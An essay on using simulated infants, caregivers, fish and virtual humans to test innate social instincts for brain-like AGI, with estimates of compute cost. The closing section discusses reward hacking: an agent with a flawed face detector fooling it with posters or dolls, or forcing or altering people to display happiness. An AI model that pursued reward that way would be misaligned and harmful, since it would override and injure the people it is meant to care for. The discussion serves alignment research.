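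Gridworlds can include such traps with little extra work. The designer could add a statue whose cell always reads "looking at you", or a companion whose gaze number is missing when it stands in shadow. But the designer has to think of each trap. It would be more systematic to run the intended detector once on a large set of rendered pictures and record how often it fires for each object, distance and angle. The gridworld could then draw its flag from that table instead of from the true state of the world, so that a poster seen from the front would fool the agent as often as it fools the detector. The agent would still meet only the errors in the table, whereas an agent moving freely through a rendered world could find a spot where a lamp and two door handles line up to look like a face.

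## Which simulators give agents faces, voices or skin?

Several simulators already let an agent see a rendered world through a camera, and some of these worlds contain people. Testing a social instinct also requires a partner whose face, voice or touch changes with what the partner feels or attends to, and a learning agent that can sense the change. Simulators of infants come closest to meeting these conditions, because their makers want to study how babies learn from the people around them.

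### A mother on a schedule

In *SEDRo*, Pothula, Mondol and colleagues (2020) set out to simulate a baby's experience from the womb to twelve months. Their agent has 53 motors and 2,110 touch sensors, which are densest on the face, lips and hands. Each sensor detects only whether there is contact, so the agent can't tell a light touch from a firm one. Each eye combines a sharp central image, 8 degrees wide, with a blurrier one that covers 100 degrees. At the distance of the woman's face in the newborn gaze experiments, the agent would see only part of a face sharply at a time, and would have to look directly at the eyes to tell where they were pointing.

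SEDRo gives the agent information about its body, such as the amount of food in its stomach, but no rewards. The agent's own code determines which bodily states are good or bad. This suits Byrnes's scheme, since a researcher could add a compassion/spite circuit to the agent without changing the simulated world.

The world also contains a mother. To create a scene, the researchers choose an interaction from developmental psychology, write a script and record actors with motion capture. Some exchanges start at preset times, and others start when the infant coos or touches a toy, so the mother's behavior depends a little on what the agent does. She can't hold a back-and-forth conversation, because programming sensible replies for every situation would be infeasible. Pothula and colleagues chose the first year of life partly because they think talk between mothers and babies is mostly one-directional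 at that age. The still-face studies suggest that babies care more about getting a response than that view assumes.

The mother's job includes teaching the infant language, but hearing is not among the agent's listed senses, which are touch, vision, acceleration, gravity and the position of its own limbs.

SEDRo's most useful idea for testing instincts may be its plan to give the agent the same tests as babies and compare the ages at which each passes. The planned tests include whether the agent prefers faces, follows gaze and makes eye contact. An agent with a coded face detector would then have to do more than look at faces, and might have to reproduce the gap between one and three months when babies' preference for still pictures of faces seems to disappear. As of 2020 the team had developed one test, which tracks where the agent looks as a rod moves, but the tests of faces and gaze were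 still only planned.

### An infant with skin

MIMo, the "multi-modal infant model", simulates the body in more detail. In *MIMo*, Mattern, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) modelled it on an average 18-month-old. It has a camera in each eye, a sense of balance, a sense of its joints and touch sensors all over its body. The touch sensors measure the force pressing into the skin and the friction along it, so MIMo could in principle detect the difference between a pat and a shove, or a mother tightening her grip. To detect a caress, a programmer would have to work out the stroking speed from the order in which neighbouring sensors respond. The skin doesn't sense warmth, which is another cue to a caress.

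MIMo can show a neutral face or any of six emotions: enjoyment, sadness, surprise, disgust, anger and fear. Each face is a picture wrapped around the head, and the programmer changes the expression by swapping the picture. Mattern and colleagues suggest using the faces to show an agent's internal state to other agents. The programmer has to write the rule that links the two, such as one that shows the sad face whenever the agent's food store falls below a fifth. A second MIMo could then see an expression that depends on its partner's state.

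MIMo can't learn what a smile means by feeling itself smile, because the simulator changes its expression by swapping a picture, without moving any joint that MIMo could feel. It would need to use a mirror or learn from situations it shares with others, as people with Möbius syndrome probably do.

Gaze looks more promising. MIMo's eyes can turn 45 degrees to either side, and by default each camera has 256 pixels across 60 degrees, or about four pixels per degree. MIMo would see an eye the size of those in the newborn experiment (3 by 6 degrees) as a patch of about 12 by 24 pixels, enough to show where the iris is. At three times the distance, the patch would shrink to about 4 by 8 pixels.

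The current version also lets a programmer choose how blurred the picture should be. López, Lenz and colleagues (2025), in *MIMo grows! Simulating body and sensory development in a multimodal infant model*, gave MIMo a body that grows from birth to 24 months and eyesight that sharpens with age. They treat an image as a mixture of coarse and fine light-dark patterns and weaken the fine ones:

share of contrast kept = 1 − *f* ÷ *a*, or 0 if *f* is greater than *a*

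Here *f* is the number of light-dark cycles per degree of view, and *a* is the finest pattern the infant can see at its age, in the same units. The white, iris and white of a nearby eye make roughly one cycle across 6 degrees, so *f* is about 0.17. If *a* is 1, 83% of the contrast survives. At three times the distance, *f* is 0.5 and half the contrast survives, and at six times the distance, *f* is 1 and the pattern disappears. The difference between direct and slightly averted gaze is a finer detail, so it would disappear at a shorter distance. A coded eye-contact detector might therefore work when the infant is held close but fail across a room, even if the eyes are drawn sharply.

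Mattern and colleagues trained MIMo to reach for a ball, stand up, touch parts of its own body and catch a falling ball. None of these tasks involves another person. López and colleagues list hearing and pain as work in progress and say they would like to add social partners.

### A caregiver that replays recordings

*Infant simulator with an embodied caregiver* (Vaculinova and Hoffmann, 2026) adds a caregiver to MIMo. An actor in a motion-capture suit held and soothed a newborn-sized doll in eight recorded scenes of up to 40 seconds each. In some she sways with the doll in her arms or rests it on her shoulder, in others she strokes its back, and in one she holds it away from her, face to face. The simulator replays her motions on an adult body, while a physics engine computes how the infant's body settles and where the two bodies press together.

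The program labels every touch on the infant's skin according to whether it came from the infant's own body, the caregiver or the surroundings. The labels matter for an instinct that makes contact comforting, because if the circuit responded to any touch, a mattress or the infant's own hand would activate it.

But the label is a shortcut, much like the "4" that marks an agent in a gridworld, since a real baby has to work out who is touching it. Self-touch should be fairly easy to recognise, because when MIMo puts a hand on its leg, sensors in both respond, whereas another person's hand sets off only those in the leg. A mattress also sets off only one patch of skin, so MIMo would need another clue, such as movement or warmth, to tell it from a caregiver.

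To check the simulated touches, Vaculinova and Hoffmann covered the actor's upper body in paint and photographed the marks it left on the doll. The simulation detected most of the touched areas but missed contact with the head, partly because it modeled the head as a sphere, which is a poor match for a baby's head. The simulated infant touched itself with its hands at rates broadly similar to those coded from videos of real babies, but for a different reason. Real babies explore their bodies, whereas the caregiver's movements pressed the simulated infant's limbs against its body.

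The simulated caregiver doesn't respond to the infant, which lies limp and moves only when the caregiver or gravity moves it. Even if a researcher gave the infant working muscles, the caregiver would keep swaying whether the infant reached out or pushed away. *Simulating Infant First-Person Sensorimotor Experience via Motion Retargeting from Babies to Humanoids* (2026) transfers real babies' movements to simulated bodies. This could make the infant less limp, but both bodies would then be replaying recorded movements without responding to each other.

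Replaying a recorded cuddle could still train part of Byrnes's model, since it might teach a short-term predictor what a caregiver looks and feels like. Trial-and-error learning would be limited, because it needs actions that change what happens next, and the infant could at most alter the contact by shifting its own body. An instinct that depends on the caregiver responding to the infant would never be triggered.

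In the face-to-face scene, the infant's cameras show the caregiver's head and upper body throughout. Vaculinova and Hoffmann describe no facial expression or voice, so the infant has little sign of how the caregiver feels. They hope later versions will let both partners act and react. One experiment they propose would reward the infant for keeping the caregiver's face in view while avoiding uncomfortable pressure.

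### Raising fish in a copy of their tank

Experimenters can control everything a fish sees but not everything a baby sees, so it is hard to judge whether a simulated mother is realistic enough. In a digital twin experiment, researchers choose a study of animals raised in controlled surroundings, build a virtual copy of those surroundings, raise artificial agents there and give them the same test as the animals. If the agents behave differently from the animals, a difference in upbringing is less likely to be the cause.

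*Parallel development of social preferences in fish and machines* (McGraw, Lee and Wood, 2023) recreated in simulation a 2004 zebrafish study by Raymond Engeszer and colleagues. After months with companions of one colouring, the real fish preferred that colouring, whatever their own was. In the simulation, four orange agents grew up together in one white cup and four blue agents in another. Each agent saw through one 64 × 64 pixel camera and could swim forward or turn.

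The agents' only reward was curiosity. At each step, a network predicted a compressed version of what the agent would see next, and the reward was the size of the error. The compression favoured things the agent's own movements affected. The code did not identify fish or specifically reward being with others.

After a million steps, the researchers switched off learning and put each agent in a tank between a group of the familiar colour and a group of the other colour. On average, the agents spent 85.9% of their time near the familiar colour, compared with 50% expected by chance. But five agents spent more than 90% of their time there, and the other three spent between 55% and 63%. All eight had the same code and differed only in their random starting weights and their experience during training. An experimenter who tested an instinct in only one or two agents could easily mistake this chance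 variation for an effect.

McGraw and colleagues think the agents followed their companions because nothing else in the cup was so hard to predict. Curiosity alone would eventually have led the agents to follow unfamiliar fish, and the researchers say the preference probably wouldn't have developed if learning had never stopped. The result therefore depends on their decision to limit learning to a critical period. Real animals have critical periods too, but the experiment doesn't show that zebrafish develop the preference this way.

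It does show that an agent can come to prefer familiar companions without an innate detector for them. This makes a coded instinct harder to test, because agents with a conspecific flag might stay close together out of curiosity alone. The experimenter has to compare them with agents that have curiosity but no flag. Staying close is also a much weaker result than compassion, since curiosity gives an agent no reason to care whether its companion is in pain.

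*Parallel development of social behavior in biological and artificial fish* (McGraw, Lee and Wood, 2024) tested the explanation further. Four curiosity algorithms all produced grouping. Agents raised alone showed little or no preference for a colour, and cutting the curiosity reward to a thousandth of its strength weakened that preference. Other agents still formed groups in a virtual ocean with drifting particles and rippling light, so grouping didn't require fish to be the only things moving.

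This later paper also compared how grouping develops, using a rule that other researchers had fitted to real zebrafish. If a fish has *N*₁ companions on one side and *N*₂ on the other, the chance that it turns towards the first side is

*s* × *N*₁ ÷ (*N*₁ + *N*₂) + (1 − *s*) × ½

where *s* is the share of time the fish spends interacting. With two companions on the left, one on the right and *s* = 0.54, it turns left 59% of the time. In real fish, *s* rose from 0.01 at six days old to 0.47 at 24 days and 0.54 in adults. In the artificial fish it rose during training to similar or higher values.

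The match was not perfect. Real fish spent about 62% of their time near the familiar colour, while most of the artificial ones spent nearly all of their time there. Real fish swam beside and behind one another, but the artificial ones mostly swam in line. McGraw and colleagues suggest that the formations differed because a zebrafish has an eye on each side of its head, while their agents had one camera at the front. If so, the position of a sensor was enough to change how the agents grouped, and an experimenter could easily have attributed the difference to the learning algorithm.

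The artificial fish could recognise companions from colour and movement, but their eyesight would be too coarse to make out human gaze. Their vision had 64 pixels across 140 degrees, so an eye 6 degrees wide would span fewer than three pixels. A digital twin of a newborn gaze experiment would need much sharper vision and a partner with eyes.

Samantha Wood, a collaborator of the group at Indiana University, described more recent digital twin work in a March 2026 talk. She said that perceptual and cognitive abilities can emerge when flexible, general-purpose networks learn inside bodies whose structure suits the task (Wood, 2026). Her account gives built-in structure a larger role than the fish papers did, but places it in the body rather than in a social circuit.

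### People as obstacles

Household simulators train robots to find their way around homes, and most now include human figures. In *Habitat-GS*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) list some kind of humanoid in Habitat, iGibson, AI2-THOR, SAPIEN, Nvidia's Isaac Sim and ThreeDWorld, the simulator used in the experiment with featureless robots. They consider the figures in the earlier research simulators too crude to show fine details of human appearance and movement.

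One simulator builds people from many small, soft-edged blobs of colour, which reproduce details such as hair and wrinkled clothes. But these people walk along paths the program computed in advance. The learning agent is a robot that has to reach a target without bumping into anyone. It receives colour images and distances, but no sound or touch. When a step would take it into a person, the program cuts the step short.

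Xia and colleagues measure how far the robot intrudes into the one-metre space around each person. A robot could score well by treating people as moving obstacles, even if its behaviour looks considerate. The simulator would be a reasonable place to test whether a face detector recognises lifelike people at different distances and angles. It can't be used to test a compassion circuit, because nothing that happens to the simulated people makes them better or worse off.

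### Faces that hold a conversation

Simulators of conversation have more expressive faces. In *Learning When to Ask*, Cenacchi, Richards and Cao (2025) turned recorded clinical interviews into 276 virtual patients with synchronised speech, facial movements, gaze and posture. The patients are MetaHumans, detailed digital people for the Unreal game engine. A simulated robot interviews them about depression and post-traumatic stress and uses reinforcement learning to decide when to speak, nod or wait.

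Here a learning agent receives three of the four channels, and the signals are somewhat connected to the partner's state because they come from interviews with people whose symptoms the researchers knew. But the agent doesn't learn to see or hear, because existing software, trained on recordings of people, first turns each patient's face and voice into measurements. The software replaces the innate detectors and much of the learning that a test of Byrnes's circuit would need to examine.

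Cenacchi and colleagues also train the agent not to react to small changes in a patient's expression, gaze or tone. They make a change, such as slightly lowering the patient's brow, and penalise the agent if its behaviour changes in response. This keeps an interviewer steady when the measurements are noisy, but a test of a social instinct would have to measure whether a slightly sadder face made any difference. The reward for rapport wouldn't help with such a test either, because it depends on response times and interruptions and not on whether the patient seems comforted.

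Another approach is to generate the partner's reactions during the conversation. *Embodied AI Agents* (2025) describes models that take the speech of two people and produce matching facial expressions and gestures. Such a partner could react to what the learner had just said, which a recorded caregiver can't do. The models are meant to make virtual characters more natural for human users, not to raise an agent from scratch. A newborn agent can't speak, and a model trained on conversation might respond to its babble almost at random. The partner's expressions would also depend on the words spoken rather than on its own needs. Before its sadness could test compassion, a programmer would have to connect it to something going badly for the partner, such as hunger or an injury.

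Generative video world models could supply faces without anyone building them. A neural network produces each frame from the earlier frames and the agent's latest action, rather than drawing it from a stored scene. A person on the screen might smile back, but the program would contain no number for how pleased that person was. An experimenter therefore could not check whether the agent had read the smile correctly, or use the person's true mood to tell whether the agent lacked skill or motive. Video alone would also give the agent no sense of touch.

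The table compares what the learning agent receives in each simulator.

| Simulator | Gaze and expression | Voice | Touch | Does the partner respond? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEDRo | A visible mother; gaze tests planned | The mother speaks, but the agent has no listed sense of hearing | On/off sensors over the body | To coos and touched toys |
| MIMo | Movable eyes; six emotional faces that the programmer switches | None | Pressure and friction over the body | No partner in the demonstrations |
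| MIMo with caregiver | The caregiver's head is in view; no expression described | None described | As in MIMo, with the source of each touch labelled | No, it replays recordings |
| Virtual fish tanks | Only body colour and movement | None | None | Yes, during training |
| Habitat-GS | Lifelike people on preset walks | None | None | No |
| MetaHuman patients | Both, after other software has measured them | Yes, also after processing | None | Yes, by answering questions |

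## What does each channel cost to add?

Adding a channel to a simulated world makes an experiment more demanding in four ways. The world has to produce the signal, for instance by drawing a face or calculating an echo. The agent needs a larger network and more training to process it. A partner has to behave in a way that gives the signal meaning. And the added complexity makes it harder to tell what caused a result. Published speed figures mostly measure signal production, which for images has become one of the smaller demands.

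### How many pixels does a glance need?

Suppose an agent's camera has a 90-degree view and an image 64 pixels wide, a common size in reinforcement learning. Each pixel then covers about 1.4 degrees. Something of width *w* at distance *d* takes up an angle of

angle = 2 × arctan(*w* ÷ 2*d*)

At one metre, a face 15 cm wide spans 8.6 degrees, or about six pixels. An iris 12 mm wide spans 0.7 degrees, which is half a pixel.

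A width of six pixels is barely enough for a face. In the newborn experiments, each dark blob was about a seventh as wide as the head, so in a six-pixel head it would be slightly narrower than a pixel. An image 128 pixels wide would make each blob nearly two pixels wide, but would have four times as many pixels in total. That is still a small image, so adding a crude face takes little compute.

Gaze requires far more pixels. Putting five pixels across the iris takes about 7.3 pixels per degree, which makes a 90-degree view about 655 pixels wide. A square image of that width has roughly 105 times as many pixels as the 64-pixel one. These figures assume that every pixel covers the same angle. In an ordinary flat image, pixels in the middle cover a larger angle than those at the edge, so the image would have to be about 830 pixels wide to keep five pixels across the iris of a face straight ahead.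 Even five pixels give only a rough reading, because a 10-degree turn of the eye moves the iris about 2 mm, or a little under one pixel.

The agent needs this detail only where the eyes are. A second camera with a 10-degree view and the same resolution needs 73 × 73 pixels, and at one metre it covers 17.5 cm, enough for the whole face. Adding the 64 × 64 pixel wide view brings the total to 9,425 pixels, about 2% of the uniform image. Engineers call this foveation, and it resembles human vision, which has a small sharp centre that moves from place to place.

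Foveation also reduces computation inside the agent. Many image networks cut a picture into patches and treat each patch as one unit, called a token. *Look, Focus, Act* (2025), a robotics paper, describes a layout with small patches around the point of gaze and larger ones further out. This layout needs 20 tokens, compared with 324 for a uniform grid of fine patches. In networks that compare every token with every other, the number of comparisons falls by a factor of about 260, and the rest of the computation falls roughly in proportion to the number of tokens. The layout doesn't fit networks already trained on uniform grids, but that matters less here because an agent meant to learn from scratch wouldn't use one. *FOVI* (2026) adds that some simulators could also reduce the work of drawing the scene by tracing fewer rays of light outside the sharp centre.

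Something still has to aim the sharp patch. *Efficient Semantic Understanding from Digital Foveation* (2026) uses simple rules that need no training. The patch moves to whatever stands out and then does not go straight back to it. In a test of social instincts, an innate face detector could find a face in the coarse image and move the patch there, much as the superior colliculus is thought to direct a newborn's eyes. But if the detector missed the face, the agent would miss the person's gaze too. The experimenter would need to record where the patch pointed to tell a failure to find the face from a failure to read the gaze.

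Moving the caregiver closer also reduces the number of pixels needed. At 30 cm the same iris spans 2.3 degrees, so an image only about 197 pixels wide puts five pixels across it. That image has nine times as many pixels as the small one, instead of 105 times as many. A simulated caregiver who often leans in close would keep the computation for eye contact manageable even without a movable patch.

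### Drawing the world and learning from it

In *SocialJax*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) timed nine small gridworlds in which agents can share, clean up or exploit one another. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives figures for a strategy game on a grid. In *PyBatchRender*, Rudakov, Shock and Cowley (2026) simultaneously rendered many copies of a very simple 3D scene, a pole balancing on a cart. *EnvDreamer* (2026) describes detailed worlds built in the Unreal game engine.

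| World | Steps or frames per second | Hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Two-player strategy game on a grid | 42.8 million | One H200 graphics processor |
| Social gridworlds, 4,096 copies | 0.6 to 3.4 million | One A100, 14 processor cores |
| Cart and pole, 64 × 64 image | 1.6 million | One RTX 4090 |
| Cart and pole, 512 × 512 image | 61,000 | One RTX 4090 |
| Detailed Unreal worlds, three copies | 360 | One RTX 5090 |

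Only the two cart-and-pole rows were measured on the same hardware, so the other ratios in the table mean little. The Unreal figure is also a ceiling set by the developers, who cap each copy at 120 frames a second to keep the physics stable. Between the two cart-and-pole rows, the image grows 64-fold and the speed drops only 26-fold.

Comparisons on a single machine show how much speed depends on the software. The strategy game ran about 78 times faster than an older version on the same processor. *JAXenstein* (2026) reports that, on one desktop computer with an RTX 3090, its simple first-person mazes ran about three times faster than ViZDoom, an established simulator based on the game *Doom*. An experimenter who adds faces to a slow simulator may therefore mistake the simulator's slowness for an effect of the faces.

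Beyond a certain speed, though, faster drawing hardly helps, because the agent can't learn from the frames quickly enough. Rudakov and colleagues cite a rate of 30,000 to 50,000 frames a second for PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, on an RTX 4090. *stable-envs-v1* (2026) describes a library that runs simulated worlds up to 24 times faster but speeds up overall training by at most a third. If both maximum speedups came from the same task, running the world took only about a quarter of the original training time.

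In gridworlds, too, running the world takes only a small share of the training time. Guo and colleagues trained agents for a billion steps in their simplest world, Coins, within three hours. At the speed in the table, running the world accounts for about five minutes of that. In *LOVE in a simbox is all you need*, Cannell likewise expects memory for the agents' minds to be the main constraint.

Images therefore add most of their computation inside the agent. Rudakov and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents that learned from pixels needed orders of magnitude more training data than agents that received the same facts as a short list of numbers. At 40,000 frames a second, a million steps take 25 seconds and a hundred million take about 42 minutes. Larger images would also lower the frame rate, which is a good reason to keep the sharp patch small.

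The fastest figures come from PyBatchRender, which doesn't yet support bodies that bend and move as a person's do, and a face needs this. Rudakov and colleagues warn that adding such bodies naively would undo much of the speedup. MIMo avoids most of that slowdown by swapping flat pictures on the head, which allows a smile but not one that spreads gradually.

### Echoes are expensive, voices are not

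Tone of voice takes very little data. One second of a pitch contour, read 100 times a second, is 100 numbers. Even one second of raw recording at 22,050 samples a second contains less than a fifth as many numbers as ten small colour images. *Agents that Listen* (2021) used that sampling rate to add sound to ViZDoom. Game engines normally play sound in real time for human players, so the developers had the processor compute the sound without playing it, which let them run hundreds of copies of the game at once.

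Most of the computation goes into simulating how a room changes the sound. *SoundSpaces 2.0* (Chen, Schissler and colleagues, 2022) calculates how sound travels through scanned homes. On a Xeon Gold 6230 processor, its best quality setting ran at 0.9 updates a second with one thread and 4 with five. A faster setting reached 33.5 with five threads, but with a 9.5% error in how long echoes last. An agent trained to find a sound on the fast setting did almost as well, within 1%, when tested on the best one.

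Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *PathRIR*, explain why echoes take so much computation. A common method treats each reflection as a separate copy of the speaker behind the wall, and in a box-shaped room the number of copies grows with the cube of the maximum number of bounces. Allowing one bounce gives 7 paths to compute, including the direct one, and allowing up to ten gives 1,561. Xu and colleagues trained a network to skip the unimportant paths, which was 279 times faster than a standard program at ten bounces but slower at two to six. A test of prosody could leave echoes out, since the direct sound already contains the voice's melody.

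Movement is harder to simulate than echoes. *A conceptual framework for learning to listen by reward* (2026) reports that the usual acoustic simulators can't handle a moving speaker or listener, and that continuously recomputing the room's acoustics would be very slow. Its own experiment plays an entire clip each time the agent takes a step. That works for a toy that keeps beeping, but a caregiver's sigh would be hard to interpret if it restarted at every step. A better method from Chen and colleagues blends the sound from successive positions, but the 2026 paper reports that the code is now in an abandoned branch of its simulator. For a social test, a game engine's simple audio, in which sound mainly fades with distance, is probably the sensible choice.

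### A cuddle is the slowest moment

Whole-body touch is harder to simplify. Mattern and colleagues timed MIMo on an older desktop with a GTX 1070 graphics card and an AMD FX-8350 processor. With touch over the whole body and two 256-pixel eyes, each simulated second took 0.69 seconds to compute, mostly because of touch and vision. MIMo normally acts 100 times per simulated second, so it runs at about 145 steps a second, and a million steps take nearly two hours, not counting learning.

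Touch takes longer to simulate when there are more contacts, because the program has to find each one and spread its force over the neighbouring sensors. When two parts of MIMo's body touch each other, it has to do this for both parts. Five-fingered hands slow the simulation considerably because the fingers keep touching one another. Two agents with touch sensors all over their bodies would therefore take longest to simulate when they hug, which an experimenter studying affectionate touch would want them to do often.

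MIMo's rigid body also saves time, because simulating soft flesh would require far more computation. An instinct that responds to stroking speed could work with much simpler touch sensing than MIMo's skin provides. A program could divide the body into a few dozen regions and send the agent one pressure and one speed for each, but the designer would have to decide in advance that nothing else about touch matters.

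### Who decides when the partner smiles?

None of these figures includes modelling the partner's mind. Turning Zoe's eyes towards a given object takes a line or two of geometry. But a program needs a model of what she has noticed, what she wants and how she feels to decide that, when Sam drops something, she should look up, hold his gaze for a moment and then glance at the object. Her smile also has to depend on her state of mind, or Sam can't learn anything from it.

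The timing also has to depend on Sam. Suppose a scripted Zoe smiles at random, on average once every ten seconds, while a responsive Zoe smiles within a second of 80% of Sam's greetings. By chance, the scripted Zoe also smiles within a second of about 10% of them. The smiles can look identical, and a single exchange may look the same with either Zoe, because the two differ only in whether their smiles depend on what Sam does.

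Writing Zoe's responses by hand soon becomes laborious. Ten things Sam might do, six moods for Zoe and two states of attention make 120 cases, and in each one Zoe's reaction should also depend on what happened a moment earlier. SEDRo avoids this problem by giving the mother a script.

A second learning agent could replace the script, but it would roughly double the computation. It would also start without any sensible expressions, and two untrained agents may spend a long time together without learning anything from each other. A large generative model could supply better reactions from the start. At a tenth of a second each, generating a million reactions one at a time would take about 28 hours, far longer than drawing a million small images. Running many copies in parallel would shorten the wait without reducing the computation.

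For gaze and expression, believable behaviour may be harder to add than the images that show it. Nobody seems to have compared the two in a test of a social instinct. This estimate is based on how easy small images have become to render and how few of today's simulators include a partner that responds.

### Losing track of the cause

With a recorded partner, researchers can replay a caregiver's movements exactly while changing something else. Vaculinova and Hoffmann replayed the same movements with a newborn's body and a two-month-old's. The contact patterns differed, and because the caregiver's motion was the same, the difference had to come from the infant's body.

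A responsive partner removes this control. Suppose agents with a coded instinct look at Zoe slightly more often than agents without it. She smiles back at them more, which gives them more practice with faces, and by the end of training the two groups have had quite different experiences. The instinct caused the difference, but perhaps only by making the agents look at her early on.

Psychologists handle a similar problem with a yoked control, in which one participant receives whatever another participant's behaviour produced. Here the program would record everything Zoe did with one agent and replay it to a second agent with the same instinct. Both agents would receive the same smiles in the same order, but only the first could influence them. If only the first became sociable, then it mattered that Zoe's smiles depended on what the agent did.

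Each added channel also doubles the number of conditions to test. Four channels that can be on or off make 16 worlds, and testing each with and without the instinct makes 32 conditions, or 320 runs at ten per condition. If each run lasts a million steps, they would take about 26 days at MIMo's speed on the old desktop, not counting learning. At the training speed Guo and colleagues reached in Coins, on much newer hardware, they would take about an hour. Ten runs per condition may be too few, given how much identical artificial fish differed from one another.

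Rich simulators give an experimenter some control back. *stable-envs-v1* can store a sequence of events as a short list of positions and redraw it with a different appearance or resolution. A researcher could use a library like that to show a trained agent the same encounter with sharp eyes, blurred eyes and no eyes. Gan and colleagues note that their simulator can separate how an object looks from how it behaves, so that something resembling concrete bounces like rubber. Similarly, a partner could look miserable while its hidden state was fine, which would show whether the agent responds to the face or has found some other clue.

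### A thousand times faster than a parent

Real people already have believable timing, so the experimenter wouldn't need to program it, but they are slow. Byrnes estimates that a brain-like AGI could run about 1,000 times faster than a human brain, though he says the true figure might be much lower or higher. He starts from an estimate that silicon chips switch about ten million times faster than neurons operate, then allows for programmers being 10,000 times worse than the brain at doing things in parallel.

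At that speed, 5,000 hours of live contact with a person would take 208 days, while the rest of a twenty-year upbringing would take about a week. Live contact would therefore take up 97% of the training time. That share would fall to about three-quarters at 100 times human speed and to less than a quarter at 10 times.

Byrnes accepts that copies of the AGI could talk to different people at once and then combine what they learned. With 100 copies, the 5,000 hours would take about two days. He thinks this might teach slightly less than holding the same conversations one after another, and each training attempt, of which there may be many, would require 100 people. He also worries that a team that insisted on human company would fall behind competitors that had persuaded themselves it was unnecessary.

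Live human partners are impractical even for today's simple agents. If an agent acts ten times a second, a million steps with a person take 28 hours, and the billion steps of the Coins experiment would take more than three years.

Byrnes suggests using video instead, which can run at any speed the agent can handle. He thinks people learn more about social life by watching others than by being taught, and he cites anthropological work suggesting that direct instruction is rare in most cultures. A small amount of interaction could then come at the end, though he doubts it can be left out altogether.

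People could also add labels to the video. A programmer might reward the AGI for paying attention to a character labeled as happy, though Byrnes admits this idea sounds stupid. For an AGI with social instincts, he suggests labeling which characters deserve admiration. He says people tend to imitate those they admire, so programmers could use the labels to adjust whom the AGI admires. He doesn't know whether any of this would work.

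Video preserves facial expressions, gaze direction and tone of voice, often in more detail than a simulator could practically produce. For example, in a close-up of a face 500 pixels wide, an iris is about 40 pixels across. Video provides no touch, although the agent can watch other people hug. It also removes contingency, since the people on the screen can respond to one another but not to the agent.

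Video could train a short-term predictor in Byrnes's circuit to recognise people and read their moods, provided the agent also had feelings of its own to learn from. It would be harder to use video to teach the agent what earns approval. A presenter who looks into the camera seems to make eye contact with every viewer, so the agent's eye-contact detector would fire and the presenter's smile could produce a reward. But the smile would come whatever the agent had just done, so the agent couldn't learn which of its actions please people.

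## Would an instinct trained on simulated faces carry over to real people?

An agent raised in a simulated world, or on video, would eventually have to deal with real people. Its innate detector may then fire at something that isn't a person, and its predictors may have learned some quirk of the rendering that no real person has.

### Learning the outline instead of the face

Suppose a simulator draws a thin dark outline around every character and around nothing else. Whenever the agent sees a face it also sees an outline, and the detector fires. The learning rule in the earlier sections dealt with a single concept. With two, a standard extension adds up a weight for each one present:

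*p* = *w*(face) + *w*(outline)

After each encounter, each weight changes by its own learning rate times the error, *g* − *p*. If the agent learns outlines three times as fast as faces because outlines are simpler, learning stops with a weight of 0.75 on the outline and 0.25 on the face. The agent's predictions are then perfect in the simulation, but it gives 0.25 to a real person, who has a face but no outline, and 0.75 to a cartoon teapot, which has an outline but no face.

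Artificial networks make this kind of mistake. Robert Geirhos and colleagues (2019) showed standard image networks a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin, and the networks usually classified it by the skin. Lauro Langosco and colleagues (2022) found a similar error in what agents pursue. They trained agents in a game where the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents often ran past it to the end.

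The innate detector can still turn on the conspecific flag while a person is standing in front of the agent, whatever the predictor has learned. A badly trained predictor would cause errors when the agent thinks about someone absent or tries to read a mood. For example, it could learn to link distress with the one flat picture that MIMo uses for a sad face, which a real face never matches.

In *LOVE in a simbox is all you need*, Cannell says that an agent raised in a cartoon world would have no more reason to accept our world as real than we would have to accept one with four spatial dimensions. He counts this as a security advantage because such an agent is unlikely to suspect that it lives in a simulation. But an agent that doesn't accept our world as real might also fail to extend its kindness to the people in it.

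### Better than the real thing

A detector can also respond more strongly to a fake than to the real object. Biologists call such a fake a supernormal stimulus when it exaggerates a natural signal. *Fluorescent proteins function as a prey attractant* summarises the classic experiments, in which herring gull chicks responded more to a false beak with an enhanced red spot than to a realistic one, and adult birds preferred to sit on a gigantic cube-shaped "egg". The paper's own experiments suggest that a jellyfish benefits from a similar bias, because young rockfish strongly attack its fluorescent lures.

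A detector only has to distinguish its target from the other things an animal is likely to meet. If redder objects were always more likely to be beaks, evolution would not have selected against gulls responding to a red that no beak has. In a footnote to *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes supposes that an innate spider detector also fires at a bizarre visual input that is unrelated to spiders and that our ancestors met about once in 100 lifetimes. An error that rare would have done them little harm, but a screen can show the same input for hours.

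Carlos Ponce and colleagues (2019) recorded neurons in the visual cortex of macaques while a computer repeatedly altered a picture to make a neuron fire more. The resulting pictures, some of which looked like distorted pieces of faces, often made the neurons fire more than natural photographs did. These neurons were in the cortex, so they were probably not an innate detector. But this kind of search needs only a signal to increase and a way to change the picture, and an agent rewarded by a face detector could have both.

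Exaggerating a stimulus doesn't always strengthen the response. *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care* describes playing the begging calls of young cuckoos to barn swallows, which cuckoos rarely use as hosts. The researchers expected the parents to bring more food, but the males brought less, and so did the females when the calls came from cuckoos raised by a more common host. Humans are clearly vulnerable to some exaggerated stimuli. *An Attempt to Explain Visual Aesthetic Appreciation* gives chocolate and pornography as examples, and adds that artists tend to exaggerate whatever people already find rewarding to look at.

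### What would an agent do with a doll?

In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes argues that reinforcement learning steadily aligns an agent's desires with its reward function, including the function's errors. If signs of human happiness are part of the reward, an AI could get more reward by forcing people to show these signs, or by altering people to show them more often. An agent with a flawed face detector could sit in front of a poster, as in the gridworld example. A smarter agent could design better posters, fill a room with large-eyed dolls, or paint people's faces to resemble the dolls.

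Byrnes's compassion/spite circuit may be less exposed to this than a simple reward for smiling faces. He calls a reward "behaviorist" if it depends only on what happens outside the agent's head. A reward that counted smiles would be behaviorist, and a smiling doll would trigger it every time. In Byrnes's circuit, the reward also depends on what the agent is thinking, because *V* comes from the agent's own idea of how the other feels. An agent that knows a doll is cloth and stuffing may not think of it as feeling pleasure, and the circuit would then have nothing to respond to.

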